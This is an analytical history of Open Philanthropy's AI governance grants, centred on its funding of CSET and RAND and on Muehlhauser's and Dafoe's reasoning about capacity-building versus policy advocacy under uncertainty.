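Muehlhauser investigated the grant. His one-paragraph announcement, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), referred readers to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, for the reasons. CSET's staff reviewed that page before publication, so it is unlikely to contain anything that would have embarrassed the new center.

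Open Philanthropy predicted that if AI research continued to progress quickly, people would call for government action more often. Governments might respond with major funding decisions or with regulation, and either could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI. But the effects would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy thought that good information and advice could be key.

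This is a reason to prefer advisers to proposals, although Open Philanthropy did not make the comparison itself. Anyone who drafted an AI law in 2019 would have had to guess what the technology would look like when the law mattered, who would control it and what companies would already be doing. An adviser still there ten years later could respond to what had actually happened. On this view, a wrong guess wastes the money spent on a particular bill, but money spent on a good adviser keeps most of its value.

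The advice still might not be good, because an adviser in 2029 can see the details but has to work out which of them matter. Better-informed officials might also pursue the wrong aim more effectively. Open Philanthropy had no policy to propose, but its answer to this second problem was that the advice should draw officials' attention to certain risks. It thought security officials often confused technological superiority with security, and it hoped they would come to take the risk of accidents and arms races more seriously. It praised the founding team's ability to give "safety-conscious" advice.

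CSET set itself three main goals. It would assess developments in important technologies around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers. It would write reports and briefings for those policymakers, with practical policy options. And it would prepare its staff, students and affiliates for important jobs in policy.

The assessments drew on data about investment, scientific publications, patents and hardware, which Matheny thought gave the clearest view of what different countries could do. Officials of almost any opinion can use such work. The policy options came closer to advocating a policy, but readers could still choose among them. Of these activities, training people was the most purely capacity-building.

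Open Philanthropy listed these goals under a heading that included "plans for follow-up", but it gave no such plans there. It had published a list of questions for judging the results of its much smaller 2017 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, but it published no equivalent for the $55 million grant. It did not say how many officials should be using CSET's work after five years, or what would count as a sign that the work was improving their decisions.

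Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant. A new center needs a long commitment, and the money came to $11 million a year over five years. Even with CSET included, Open Philanthropy was spending less each year on AI than on global health or scientific research. It also believed this was the best chance it could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of. It called the grant an excellent bet within its hits-based approach.

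### What credibility meant

Much of the case for the grant rested on Matheny. Open Philanthropy had spoken to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and came away believing that they respected him and considered him well informed and credible. According to a footnote, these conversations were effectively reference checks and took place "on background", so Open Philanthropy did not name the people it spoke to.

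Credibility here meant that a particular audience would take Matheny seriously. Checking this was sensible, since people in the Pentagon can easily ignore a report from an unknown author. But the referees could only confirm that people like them would listen to him. It is not clear that they could judge whether his advice about a technology that did not yet exist would be right, and nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell how thorough the questions were.

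The funder also trusted him because it considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. As evidence of that shared interest, it pointed to his years in global health and to New Harvest, a nonprofit he had co-founded that supports research into making meat without raising animals. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience and national security qualifications "to a unique degree".

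Open Philanthropy had found one person with both access in Washington and an interest in catastrophic risk, which helps explain why it was prepared to build an institution around him. A former intelligence official with the same access might have had no interest in catastrophic risk, and a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute might have lacked the access.

He brought colleagues with similar standing. Dewey Murdick, who led the data science work, had been a program manager at IARPA and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material. Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy plans at the Pentagon, and James "Jamie" Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Matheny also mentioned recruits from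 the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy, where she investigated the first grant for Richard Danzig's work. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI. Her hiring gave Open Philanthropy someone inside CSET who knew its thinking well. Open Philanthropy disclosed her earlier job on the grant page.

### The reservations

Open Philanthropy published four reservations, two of which concern its central argument. It acknowledged that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, and that it could "easily be the case" that the grant was premature and CSET would have little useful advice to give.

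This is in tension with the main argument, because the uncertainty that made proposals look unwise also made advice difficult. The best reply is that if CSET had little to say about catastrophic risk in 2019, it could study other questions, train people and be ready to advise once it knew more. But that works only if the center stays interested in catastrophic risk while it spends years on questions about patents and visas.

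The second reservation was that CSET might bring about premature regulation by drawing attention to the connection between AI and security. Karnofsky had expressed almost the same fear in 2016. Open Philanthropy was reassured by its belief that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully, but it described no other safeguard. If the center's staff became convinced that the government should act, or if officials read a careful report and acted rashly, Open Philanthropy could rely only on its judgment of the founding team.

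Open Philanthropy also expected any new organisation to run into serious problems, many of them impossible to anticipate. It singled out the risk of losing Matheny, because it thought leadership mattered even more than usual in a new organisation. If he left, Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support for CSET and its agreement with the center's plans.

This was the easiest to check of Open Philanthropy's statements about the grant, because anyone could see whether CSET's director was still there. It was hard to establish whether the center's advice was premature.

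### Matheny leaves

Matheny stayed for about two years. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million for general support, and the grant page still named him as CSET's leader. On 8 March CSET announced that he was joining the Biden White House. He took senior posts at both the National Security Council and the White House's science policy office, dealing with technology and its bearing on security, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021).

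Murdick took over, first as interim director and then permanently. In August, five months after Matheny's departure was announced, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years, though the original five-year grant had more than two years left. On its page for the renewal, Open Philanthropy describes what CSET does and says the money will add to its earlier support. It does not mention Matheny's departure or say whether it had reconsidered that support.

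Open Philanthropy may have reconsidered and been satisfied. Murdick had been on the founding team, and CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick* records that he had co-founded an office at IARPA, so he shared some of Matheny's background. Toner was also still at CSET. Open Philanthropy had only promised to reconsider, and renewing its support was consistent with that. Alternatively, it may have grown used to supporting CSET and treated the warning as a formality. Muehlhauser investigated all three grants and may well have written down his reasons, but the public pages do not show which explanation is correct.

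By the time its grant was renewed, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports, according to its announcement, *New grant agreement boosts CSET funding to more than $100 million over five years*. The announcement also listed official bodies that had cited CSET's research, including the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's citation is weaker evidence that the research was useful, because Matheny had been a member. Citations show that officials found the work useful, but not whether it changed a decision.

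Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new one was validation. He said the center's work had been affecting policy and that its model was a good one. The head of a think tank would be expected to describe a large renewal this way, but it is reasonable to think Open Philanthropy would not have added so much money so early if it had been disappointed.

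Matheny's departure was a loss for CSET as an institution, but it was also close to what Open Philanthropy had funded the center to achieve. The funder wanted well-informed people near the decisions, and one of CSET's goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs. Its founder had just taken one in the White House, where some of his staff joined him. The 2019 grant page warned that he might leave, but did not mention that his leaving could also be a sign that the plan was working.

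### The money follows him to RAND

Matheny left the White House in 2022 to become president and chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon and other parts of the American government. He started on 5 July (Edwards, 2022, *Jason Matheny to Become RAND Corp. President, CEO*).

Open Philanthropy had funded RAND before, but on a small scale. Its *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes a $103,000 award for a report on marijuana legalisation. In April 2023, nine months after Matheny arrived, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for him to spend at his discretion. He put it into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA and CSET and in the White House.

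Matheny later received similar gifts of $10.5 million in October 2023, $2.5 million in April 2024, $5 million apparently in July 2024, and $2.5 million in May 2025. Another $6 million, given some time after July 2024, went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Besides training and research, he used some of the money for RAND's graduate school and a new center for the study of China. With the first gift, these gifts total $32 million.

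Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team gave RAND another $14 million, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which brings the total to $46 million. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported a biosecurity gift of $10 million in May 2023, which was probably an earlier figure for the same gift.

Open Philanthropy gave the money to RAND, but the wording of the gifts left the choice of projects to Matheny. It relied on his judgment and reported his choices afterwards, whereas in 2019 it had at least published CSET's goals along with the grant. The RAND gifts are an unusually literal application of Muehlhauser's advice to fund great people.

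After Matheny left CSET, Open Philanthropy supported both CSET and RAND, which he later led. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had come to see CSET as worth funding without him, and that it remained as confident in him as ever. He was still running RAND in May 2026, when it announced a new head for its national security division (RAND, 2026).

### Adding up CSET's funding

Other donors contributed to CSET, though most gave much less. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, mainly supported CSET's CyberAI project, which studies how AI affects hacking and defence against it. The foundation first gave $2 million in November 2019, according to its *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program*. It later made a larger grant for the same project and two small ones for the center, in 2023 and 2024.

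| Date | Donor | Amount | Term and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | Five years, to launch CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | Two years, CyberAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | Three years, general support |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3,000,000 | Three years, CyberAI |
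| December 2023 | Hewlett Foundation | $300,000 | Two years, CSET |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | One year, CSET |

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave CyberAI another $500,000, according to CSET.

Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to $101.92 million, or $105 million using CSET's figure for the 2021 renewal. CSET announced that renewal as an increase of $42 million, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives $38.92 million. Neither announcement explains the $3.08 million difference, but both totals are consistent with CSET's statement that it had more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

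The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower figure of $97 million. That equals the first grant plus the $42 million increase, without the $8 million from January 2021. Bordelon's article mentioned the same two amounts and also omitted the smaller grant.

On any of these figures, Open Philanthropy was paying for nearly everything. It accounted for about 98% of the money that it and Hewlett had committed by August 2021.

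### Could CSET be independent?

If Open Philanthropy had not renewed its grant, CSET would have had to find another very large donor or dismiss most of its staff. Its researchers therefore had a reason to keep Open Philanthropy happy, even if nobody there ever asked them to change what they wrote.

In response, Tessa Baker, one of CSET's founding staff, told Bordelon in 2023 that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations. She also said that some of its researchers focused on harms AI was already causing. CSET's *Funding Policy* says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas. Employees must disclose outside interests that might overlap with their work, and may have to withdraw from a project.

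Murdick went further in 2021, arguing that the funding made CSET freer than other think tanks because its researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. A center that depends on small contracts has to please a series of sponsors, each with a particular report in mind, and $55 million over five years does remove much of that pressure. That freedom shrinks as the next renewal approaches, though. Baker told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy's trust in CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental" to its ability to expand the grant. CSET could choose its own reports, but within a purpose it had agreed with the funder.

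Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that it supported a variety of AI policy groups, including many that did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risk. He also rejected the suggestion that money was a motive. The suggestion arose because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by the autumn of 2023 Muehlhauser was on the company's board and Matheny was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee", and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

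This charge can't apply to the first grant, because Anthropic did not exist in January 2019. The 2021 renewal came after Moskovitz invested in the company, so its timing neither proves nor disproves the charge. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner.

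Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a different complaint to Bordelon, that lawmakers might not know about the interests behind the experts who advised them. This is less persuasive about CSET than about some of the funder's other activities, because CSET publishes a list of its donors by size, with Open Philanthropy alone in the top category, $10 million or more. Still, a senator listening to a witness from Georgetown University might not have read the list.

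How Open Philanthropy chose whom to fund is a harder question. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that the ties it described did not show donors dictating anyone's opinions, and that donors often pick people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy had said openly that it valued Matheny partly because he shared its outlook. A funder that chooses carefully at the start has little need to interfere later, so it can have a great deal of influence even if CSET's assurances about editorial control are true.

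That influence had limits. Much of CSET's early work was about national competitiveness, which suggests that the center did not exist only to repeat its funder's fears. CSET also says that it does not lobby or advocate policies, although its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. That rule suited Open Philanthropy while it had no policy of its own, but if it later found a bill it liked, it could not expect CSET to campaign for that bill.

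CSET has since gained more donors. Google.org and the Musk Foundation have each given between $1 million and just under $10 million, and Microsoft, Scale AI and the chipmaker Nvidia have given smaller sums. This makes CSET less dependent on one foundation, but some of the new money comes from the industry it studies. Its connection with its first funder has also lasted. When Murdick stepped down in September 2025, Georgetown appointed Toner interim executive director (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025).

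## 2020–2021: the reasoning set out in full

Open Philanthropy had funded AI governance work for about five years before it published a full account of its reasons. Muehlhauser wrote that account in late 2020, in a post for general readers on Open Philanthropy's website. In 2021, speaking only for himself, he wrote a franker essay for people who already knew about effective altruism and longtermism.

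He opened the 2020 post with the Nunn–Lugar Act, under which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, as an example of how much governing a technology can achieve. He then explained why he had no comparable AI law to recommend.

### Goals that could help or harm

Muehlhauser's two main examples were tighter regulation and faster AI progress. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might make developers more careful, but he pointed out that they might instead give an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI progress might speed up economic growth, and people often find it easier to cooperate when everyone can gain. But faster progress would also leave less time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI would need.

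These are factual questions, but most of the relevant facts lie in the future. If a law delayed American developers by two years, whether the delay was good would depend on who caught up in the meantime and whether safety researchers used the time well. Nobody could have observed either in 2020, or learned much about them from the law's effects on the AI systems of the time.

Muehlhauser had been unsure whether a grant would do more good than harm more often in AI governance than in technical AI research, though he thought the problem arose with technical grants too.

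### What a chance of harm does to a grant

In a footnote, Muehlhauser worked out what such uncertainty means for a funder that expects most of its grants to fail. He imagined a grant of $1 million with a 60% chance of achieving almost nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. He then imagined another $1 million grant, with the same 40% chance of producing 100 units. This one had a 40% chance of achieving almost nothing and a 20% chance of doing serious harm, which he counted as −100 units. Its expected value is

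(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000.

The riskier grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it buys only half as much benefit per dollar. Muehlhauser concluded that hits-based funders can accept more failures that have no effect than harmful ones. He added that this was just normal cost-benefit analysis.

The riskier grant still does more good than harm on average, producing 20 units for $1 million, or one per $50,000. A funder would reject it only if the most it would spend per unit was less than that. At a limit of $40,000, only the safer grant passes, while at $60,000 both do. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty was "often enough" to push a goal below the threshold, but Open Philanthropy was still working out what threshold to use for its longtermist grants. His argument therefore explains how sign uncertainty could rule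 out a policy grant, but outsiders can't use it to check whether Open Philanthropy was right to reject a particular one.

The footnote also made the harm exactly as large as the benefit. For more on sign uncertainty, Muehlhauser referred readers to *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020), a philosophy paper that questions this kind of symmetry. The paper argues that effective altruists' reasons for expecting a few interventions to do vastly more good than the rest also suggest that a few will do vastly more harm. If the harm in Muehlhauser's riskier grant were −200 units, its expected value would fall to zero, and at −300 it would be −20.

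### Four kinds of work

Muehlhauser described four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy tended to fund as a result. Two of the grantees he mentioned were GovAI, an AI governance research group that developed at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for officials, congressional staff and some members of Congress.

| Kind of work | Purpose | Examples he gave |
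|---|---|---|
| Research on how AI may develop | To learn which intermediate goals would do good | GovAI |
| Research and advocacy for a few goals | To advance goals that already looked good | Two reports on testing AI |
| Field-building | To find and support capable people | Scholarships, career advice, GovAI |
| Training and advice | To inform governments and companies | CSET, the Wilson Center |

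The research was supposed to find the right goals, and field-building and advice to ensure that somebody could act on them. If the research failed, there would still be capable people and well-informed officials, but Open Philanthropy would have no particular reason to expect them to pursue the right goals.

The footnote's arithmetic also applies to these people. An adviser can persuade a senator to support a bad law, and Open Philanthropy had already acknowledged that CSET might encourage premature regulation. Muehlhauser did not work through such a case.

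Muehlhauser did not require grantees to care about transformative AI, and he expected much of their work to deal with more immediate issues. In the same post, Open Philanthropy listed writing and other work it considered helpful, including proposals for cooperation between AI developers, studies of the semiconductor supply chain, and newsletters. Muehlhauser suspected that each had improved the odds of a good outcome, though presumably by very little, and he usually had some doubt about whether the effect was good or bad.

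### The exception: assurance

Muehlhauser did favour a few goals, including assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that an AI system is safe. He did not explain in the post why this goal passed the test when so many others did not. A likely reason is that it depends less on guesses about politics. People will want to know whether advanced AI is safe before they rely on it, whoever builds it and whatever laws apply.

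Open Philanthropy gave RAND $30,751 for exploratory research by Andrew Lohn on the state of assurance methods. It also gave Lohn $15,000 to write a paper on how well machine learning holds up in safety-critical systems.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared AI's failure rates with those that industries accept. Aviation standards range from roughly one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of the time got more than one picture in ten wrong on their first guess. Lohn calculated that a system classifying ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in a thousand hours. He concluded that AI's poor reliability was a more immediate problem than how to test it.

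Lohn also studied how AI systems perform when conditions differ from those in their training data. He took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, and degraded them in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering part of the image, each at ten strengths. He then tested five neural networks on the results. Their accuracy mostly declined gradually instead of collapsing, and networks that performed well with one kind of damage sometimes performed badly with another. AI was therefore less brittle than its critics had suggested, but too unreliable for critical uses even in good conditions.

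Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, for instance by adding independent backups or letting a person take over. Lohn noted that this has limits, since a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. His accuracy figures are now very old, but his method is still useful. It starts from the failure rate that a particular use can tolerate and works back to what the AI must achieve.

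A larger sum went to WestExec, a consulting firm co-founded by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense. According to Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*, the contract dated from February 2020 and totaled $540,000 after several updates. Flournoy wrote the report with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec.

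According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, the three authors wanted the Pentagon to create a body to coordinate AI testing, invest in research with industry and universities, and adopt a testing framework suited to machine learning. They also suggested that Congress give the Pentagon new budget powers to buy testing tools and studies, as CSET's *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively* reported.

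These are specific policy recommendations to government, so Open Philanthropy was already paying for such proposals in 2020, in an area where it felt fairly sure of the direction. The contract and the two grants for Lohn's work add up to $585,751, about 1% of CSET's first grant.

Even here, people could disagree about whether the effect would be good or bad. CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing* summarised Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz's argument that better testing would increase trust in military AI and so speed up its deployment. Flournoy also warned that if testing held up the military's use of AI, the United States might lose its technical advantage over its adversaries. Someone who mainly fears accidents with untested systems would welcome the report, but someone who mainly fears a race in military AI might not, because better assurance could make each system safer while encouraging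 armies to use many more of them. Muehlhauser had left open whether faster AI progress would be good.

CSET hosted the discussion of the report, and Danzig moderated it. Open Philanthropy had paid for the report, most of CSET's budget and some of Danzig's earlier work. Its grants could therefore reinforce one another, but agreement among the people it supported was weaker evidence than an outsider might have thought.

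According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy later gave $309,441 to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to study machine learning in safety-critical environments. The National Academies asked the study's committee to identify useful research and allowed it to report findings but not to make recommendations.

The Pentagon and its research agency DARPA have also continued to work on assurance. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), written with DARPA's support, considers how to apply established assurance principles to AI. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, covers unexpected behaviour and whether people trust a system to the right degree. The WestExec report may have influenced some of this work, but Pentagon staff were already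 working on AI testing in 2020 and gave interviews for the report, so the guidebook alone is weak evidence of influence.

### Research that produces researchers

Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI, developed a theory of why research might be worth funding even if nobody used the papers. In *AI Governance* (2020), he called it the asset-decision model. Research first produces assets, and later someone with power, perhaps a chief executive or a general, uses them to make an important decision. An asset might be a technical solution, a shared understanding of a risk, or an adviser whom officials trust.

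People can accept this model and still disagree about which assets matter. In what Dafoe called the product model, the value lies mainly in the answer to the research question. Vaccine research fits the product model well, because everyone knows what it should produce. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from doing the research, because researchers learn about the subject, gain authority, make connections and train newcomers to the field as they work.

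A paper on how to verify an international agreement on AI has very little value under the product model if no government ever negotiates such an agreement in the form its author imagined. But a diplomat may call the author ten years later about a different agreement, and under the field-building model that is a large part of the return.

Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research itself, such as expertise and standing. He thought the share was lower for technical AI safety work, but still more than half. Even so, he advised most researchers to focus on producing good research, since much of the expertise and standing comes as a by-product. Teles had made a similar point about the Federalist Society's network.

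Dafoe's main historical example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need some such control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have foreseen so early, including the bomb's technology, quarrels over Eastern Europe, and the officials' personalities. Dafoe thought that any blueprint for controlling AI written years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, but that people who had tried to write one would be better prepared.

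Experts had access to power in 1946, though, and the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control still failed. Robert Oppenheimer and others contributed to a serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. By Dafoe's account, General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. A donor who had trained all the scientists might still have had little influence over Baruch.

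The 80% figure is Dafoe's personal estimate, and he ran an institute that stood to benefit if funders believed it. He also thanked Muehlhauser for comments on the essay, so the two did not reach their similar conclusions independently.

In a footnote to the essay, which the Future of Humanity Institute also published, Dafoe wrote that the product model becomes more appropriate as a governance problem grows clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution, such as a constitution for an important new institution. Dafoe gave funders more guidance than Flynn had in 2017 about when to stop preparing, but did not suggest how they could tell that the time had come.

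He later moved closer to the decision, in the terms of his own model, by leaving GovAI for Google DeepMind, whose leaders he had been informally advising. He told 80,000 Hours that being inside the company helped him better understand its decisions and advise more of the people making them.

### Three bottlenecks

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough promising AI governance grants to spend money as quickly as it would have liked. He attributed this to three bottlenecks.

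One was a shortage of people. From a survey of effective altruists and an estimate of the movement's size, he guessed that a few thousand people worldwide had a mainly longtermist outlook. Far fewer had the skills and experience to work on AI governance, so the vast majority of the governance money had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

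Another was a lack of strategic clarity, meaning that Open Philanthropy did not know well enough which intermediate goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and they agreed on very little. They were divided on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and even on whether a very advanced system built with methods like those of the time could be reliably aligned with human values. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because there were now more veterans to disagree. People working on biosecurity, another of Open Philanthropy's causes, had found it easier to agree on a strategy.

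The remaining obstacle was the difficulty of handing Open Philanthropy's research questions to others. In a minority of cases, the research might spread dangerous information. More often, an expert who did not share the longtermist perspective would approach the question in a way that made the answer less useful. For example, an economist studying AI and jobs might do excellent work without learning anything about the risk of catastrophe.

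Each of these problems made the others harder to solve. With more strategic clarity, Open Philanthropy could have paid anyone good at pursuing the right goals, whatever their philosophy. But it needed researchers to achieve that clarity. There were few suitable longtermists, and other researchers were hard to direct. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy spent so much on increasing the supply of people.

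Open Philanthropy may have partly caused the shortage itself. One reader of the essay objected that people who are not longtermists also care a lot about extinction, since it would kill everyone alive. If that is right, Open Philanthropy might have found more suitable researchers by asking for an interest in preventing catastrophe rather than in the far future. Muehlhauser would presumably have answered that the two perspectives lead people to ask different questions, but he gave no example of a research project that this had spoiled.

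*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from November 2023, described researchers advancing concrete policy proposals while people inside and outside the field still lacked clarity about its various research programmes.

### Building credibility for later

Muehlhauser's advice to individuals followed from the lack of clarity about what to push for. He suggested that they could spend many years in dedicated service and build up credibility, "both deserved and perceived", while continuing to think about AI. Once the right policies became clearer, they might be in a position to help put them into practice.

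He was thinking of what he called an AI crunch time, a period of one to twenty years when people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He thought that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years, with security officials among those making many of the decisions. He recommended a technology policy fellowship that Open Philanthropy had set up for people who did not yet know much about policy work.

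Such a career could also help people find good policies. People who work in a government or a large company learn what it can and cannot do. An outsider reasoning from first principles can easily propose a plan that any experienced official would know is impossible. Muehlhauser advised would-be strategists to first get experience in a government or a large company, ideally both.

The drawback is that credibility takes a long time to build and is easy to lose. Someone who has spent ten years earning the trust of colleagues may hesitate to risk it by backing an unpopular proposal, or may come to agree with them that the proposal is a bad idea. There may also not be enough time to build credibility. If the crunch began in 2025, at the early end of Muehlhauser's range, a reader who started a policy career after reading the essay would have had only four years to prepare.

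He was much less encouraging about research on strategy. Several people, himself included, had tried it over the past several years, and he was not sure they had gained much clarity. But he listed some work that had helped a little, including research on when transformative AI might arrive and CSET's reports on the semiconductor supply chain. The CSET reports count in favour of Open Philanthropy's approach, because it had funded the center without telling it what to study, and some of the resulting work helped Open Philanthropy's own thinking.

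Muehlhauser had many ideas for making AI development safer. In another footnote he listed 17 overlapping layers of protection that an advanced AI project might use, including secure hardware to protect a trained model from theft, background checks, whistleblowing policies and backup plans. Several could have become policy proposals with some further work, but he offered them as a subject for study, in an essay whose main message was that few goals were clearly good.

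### When waiting pays

A small calculation shows what the case for waiting depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration, and neither Muehlhauser nor Dafoe used them. Suppose that a policy will turn out to be worth either +100 or −100, and that a funder is 55% confident that it is good. If the funder gets it adopted now, the expected value is

(0.55 × 100) − (0.45 × 100) = 10.

Now suppose that the funder can wait for a signal, such as new research, that is right 80% of the time, and act only if the signal is favourable. The chance that the policy is good and the signal is favourable is 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the chance that the policy is bad but the signal is favourable is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. Waiting is therefore worth 44 − 9 = 35, provided that the funder can still act when the signal arrives.

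The funder may not be able to act later. Let r be the probability that the opportunity remains and that people are in place to use it. Waiting is worth 35r, which is more than the 10 from acting now if r is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. A funder that is only slightly more than 50% confident should therefore wait, even at a large risk of missing the opportunity.

The result changes quickly as confidence grows.

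| Confidence that the policy is good | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 35r | 0.29 |
| 60% | 20 | 40r | 0.50 |
| 70% | 40 | 50r | 0.80 |
| 80% | 60 | 60r | never |

At 80% confidence, the funder gains nothing by waiting, even if the opportunity is certain to remain. An unfavourable signal would only lower its confidence to 50%, where acting and doing nothing are equally good, so the signal can't improve the decision.

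The example assumes that an attempt made today would certainly succeed, which is unrealistic for 2020. If the probability of success today is s, acting now at 55% confidence is worth only 10 × s, and waiting is better if r is greater than 2s/7. If s is 20%, r needs to be only about 6% for waiting to be better. At 80% confidence, waiting is better whenever r is greater than s, so a confident funder could also have reason to wait if it expected a better chance later.

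Capacity-building can raise r. If there is a 50% chance that the opportunity remains and, without further funding, a 20% chance that the right people are in place, r is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If grants for training and institutions raise the 20% to 80%, r rises to 0.4. But money spent on training does little to keep the opportunity open, and the people will arrive too late if companies or governments settle the important questions early.

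A funder can also train people and campaign for a policy at the same time, and if the campaign fails without spoiling the later opportunity, it can try again. Apart from its cost, campaigning early can only help at 80% confidence, but at 55% an early success could be a mistake because it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. At that confidence, the funder should hold back as long as r is above 2/7, even if the campaign is free.

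That last result depends on the policy being permanent. If a government would reliably repeal it after an unfavourable signal, and it did little damage in the meantime, adopting it now would also be worth 35, and waiting would have no advantage. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn was cautious mainly because the right strategic direction was uncertain. A wrong guess does more harm when the law is hard to reverse, so the case for waiting is much weaker for pilot schemes and rules that expire.

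The case for waiting is weaker still if the funder will not learn much. With a signal that is right only 60% of the time, waiting at 55% confidence is worth 15r, so r would have to be above two-thirds for waiting to be better than acting now. Muehlhauser's account of several years of research that produced little suggests that the signal may have been poor, though he also expected events to make things clearer.

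Open Philanthropy paid for recommendations on military AI testing, where it was more confident, and held back on general regulation. This fits the calculation well, provided it kept reviewing its confidence in each proposal. A funder that was used to thinking that nobody knows anything about AI policy might keep waiting after its confidence in a particular measure reached 70% or 80%.

### A reader's objection

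One reader of the 2021 essay, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, disagreed that setting intermediate goals was so hard and thought almost nobody had seriously tried. Published work in the field included impressive forecasts, but very little of what planners in areas like forestry or risk management would do, such as listing plausible goals, describing several possible futures and testing options against each. Staff at GovAI, CSET and similar organisations had repeatedly told the reader that nobody was doing this kind of policy research, or that it was some other organisation's job.

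The reader had also found it fairly easy to make progress. One sensible intermediate goal was for people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions at critical moments. That led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems, and outcome-based regulation designed by experts. The reader would have been surprised if longtermists who looked into these ideas disagreed with them.

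Muehlhauser replied that not much such work was going on at any one time, but that people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who was not already sympathetic to its conclusions. People disagreed even about the goal of making governments generally smarter about AI policy. He said that in some cases critics doubted it would matter much, rather than thinking it would do harm.

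The reply answers the charge that nobody had tried, but it is hard to assess because outsiders could not read the private work. They could not judge whether the arguments were weak or a small group of veterans was hard to persuade. Publishing some of the work, as the reader asked, would have let people from other fields find mistakes or improve on it.

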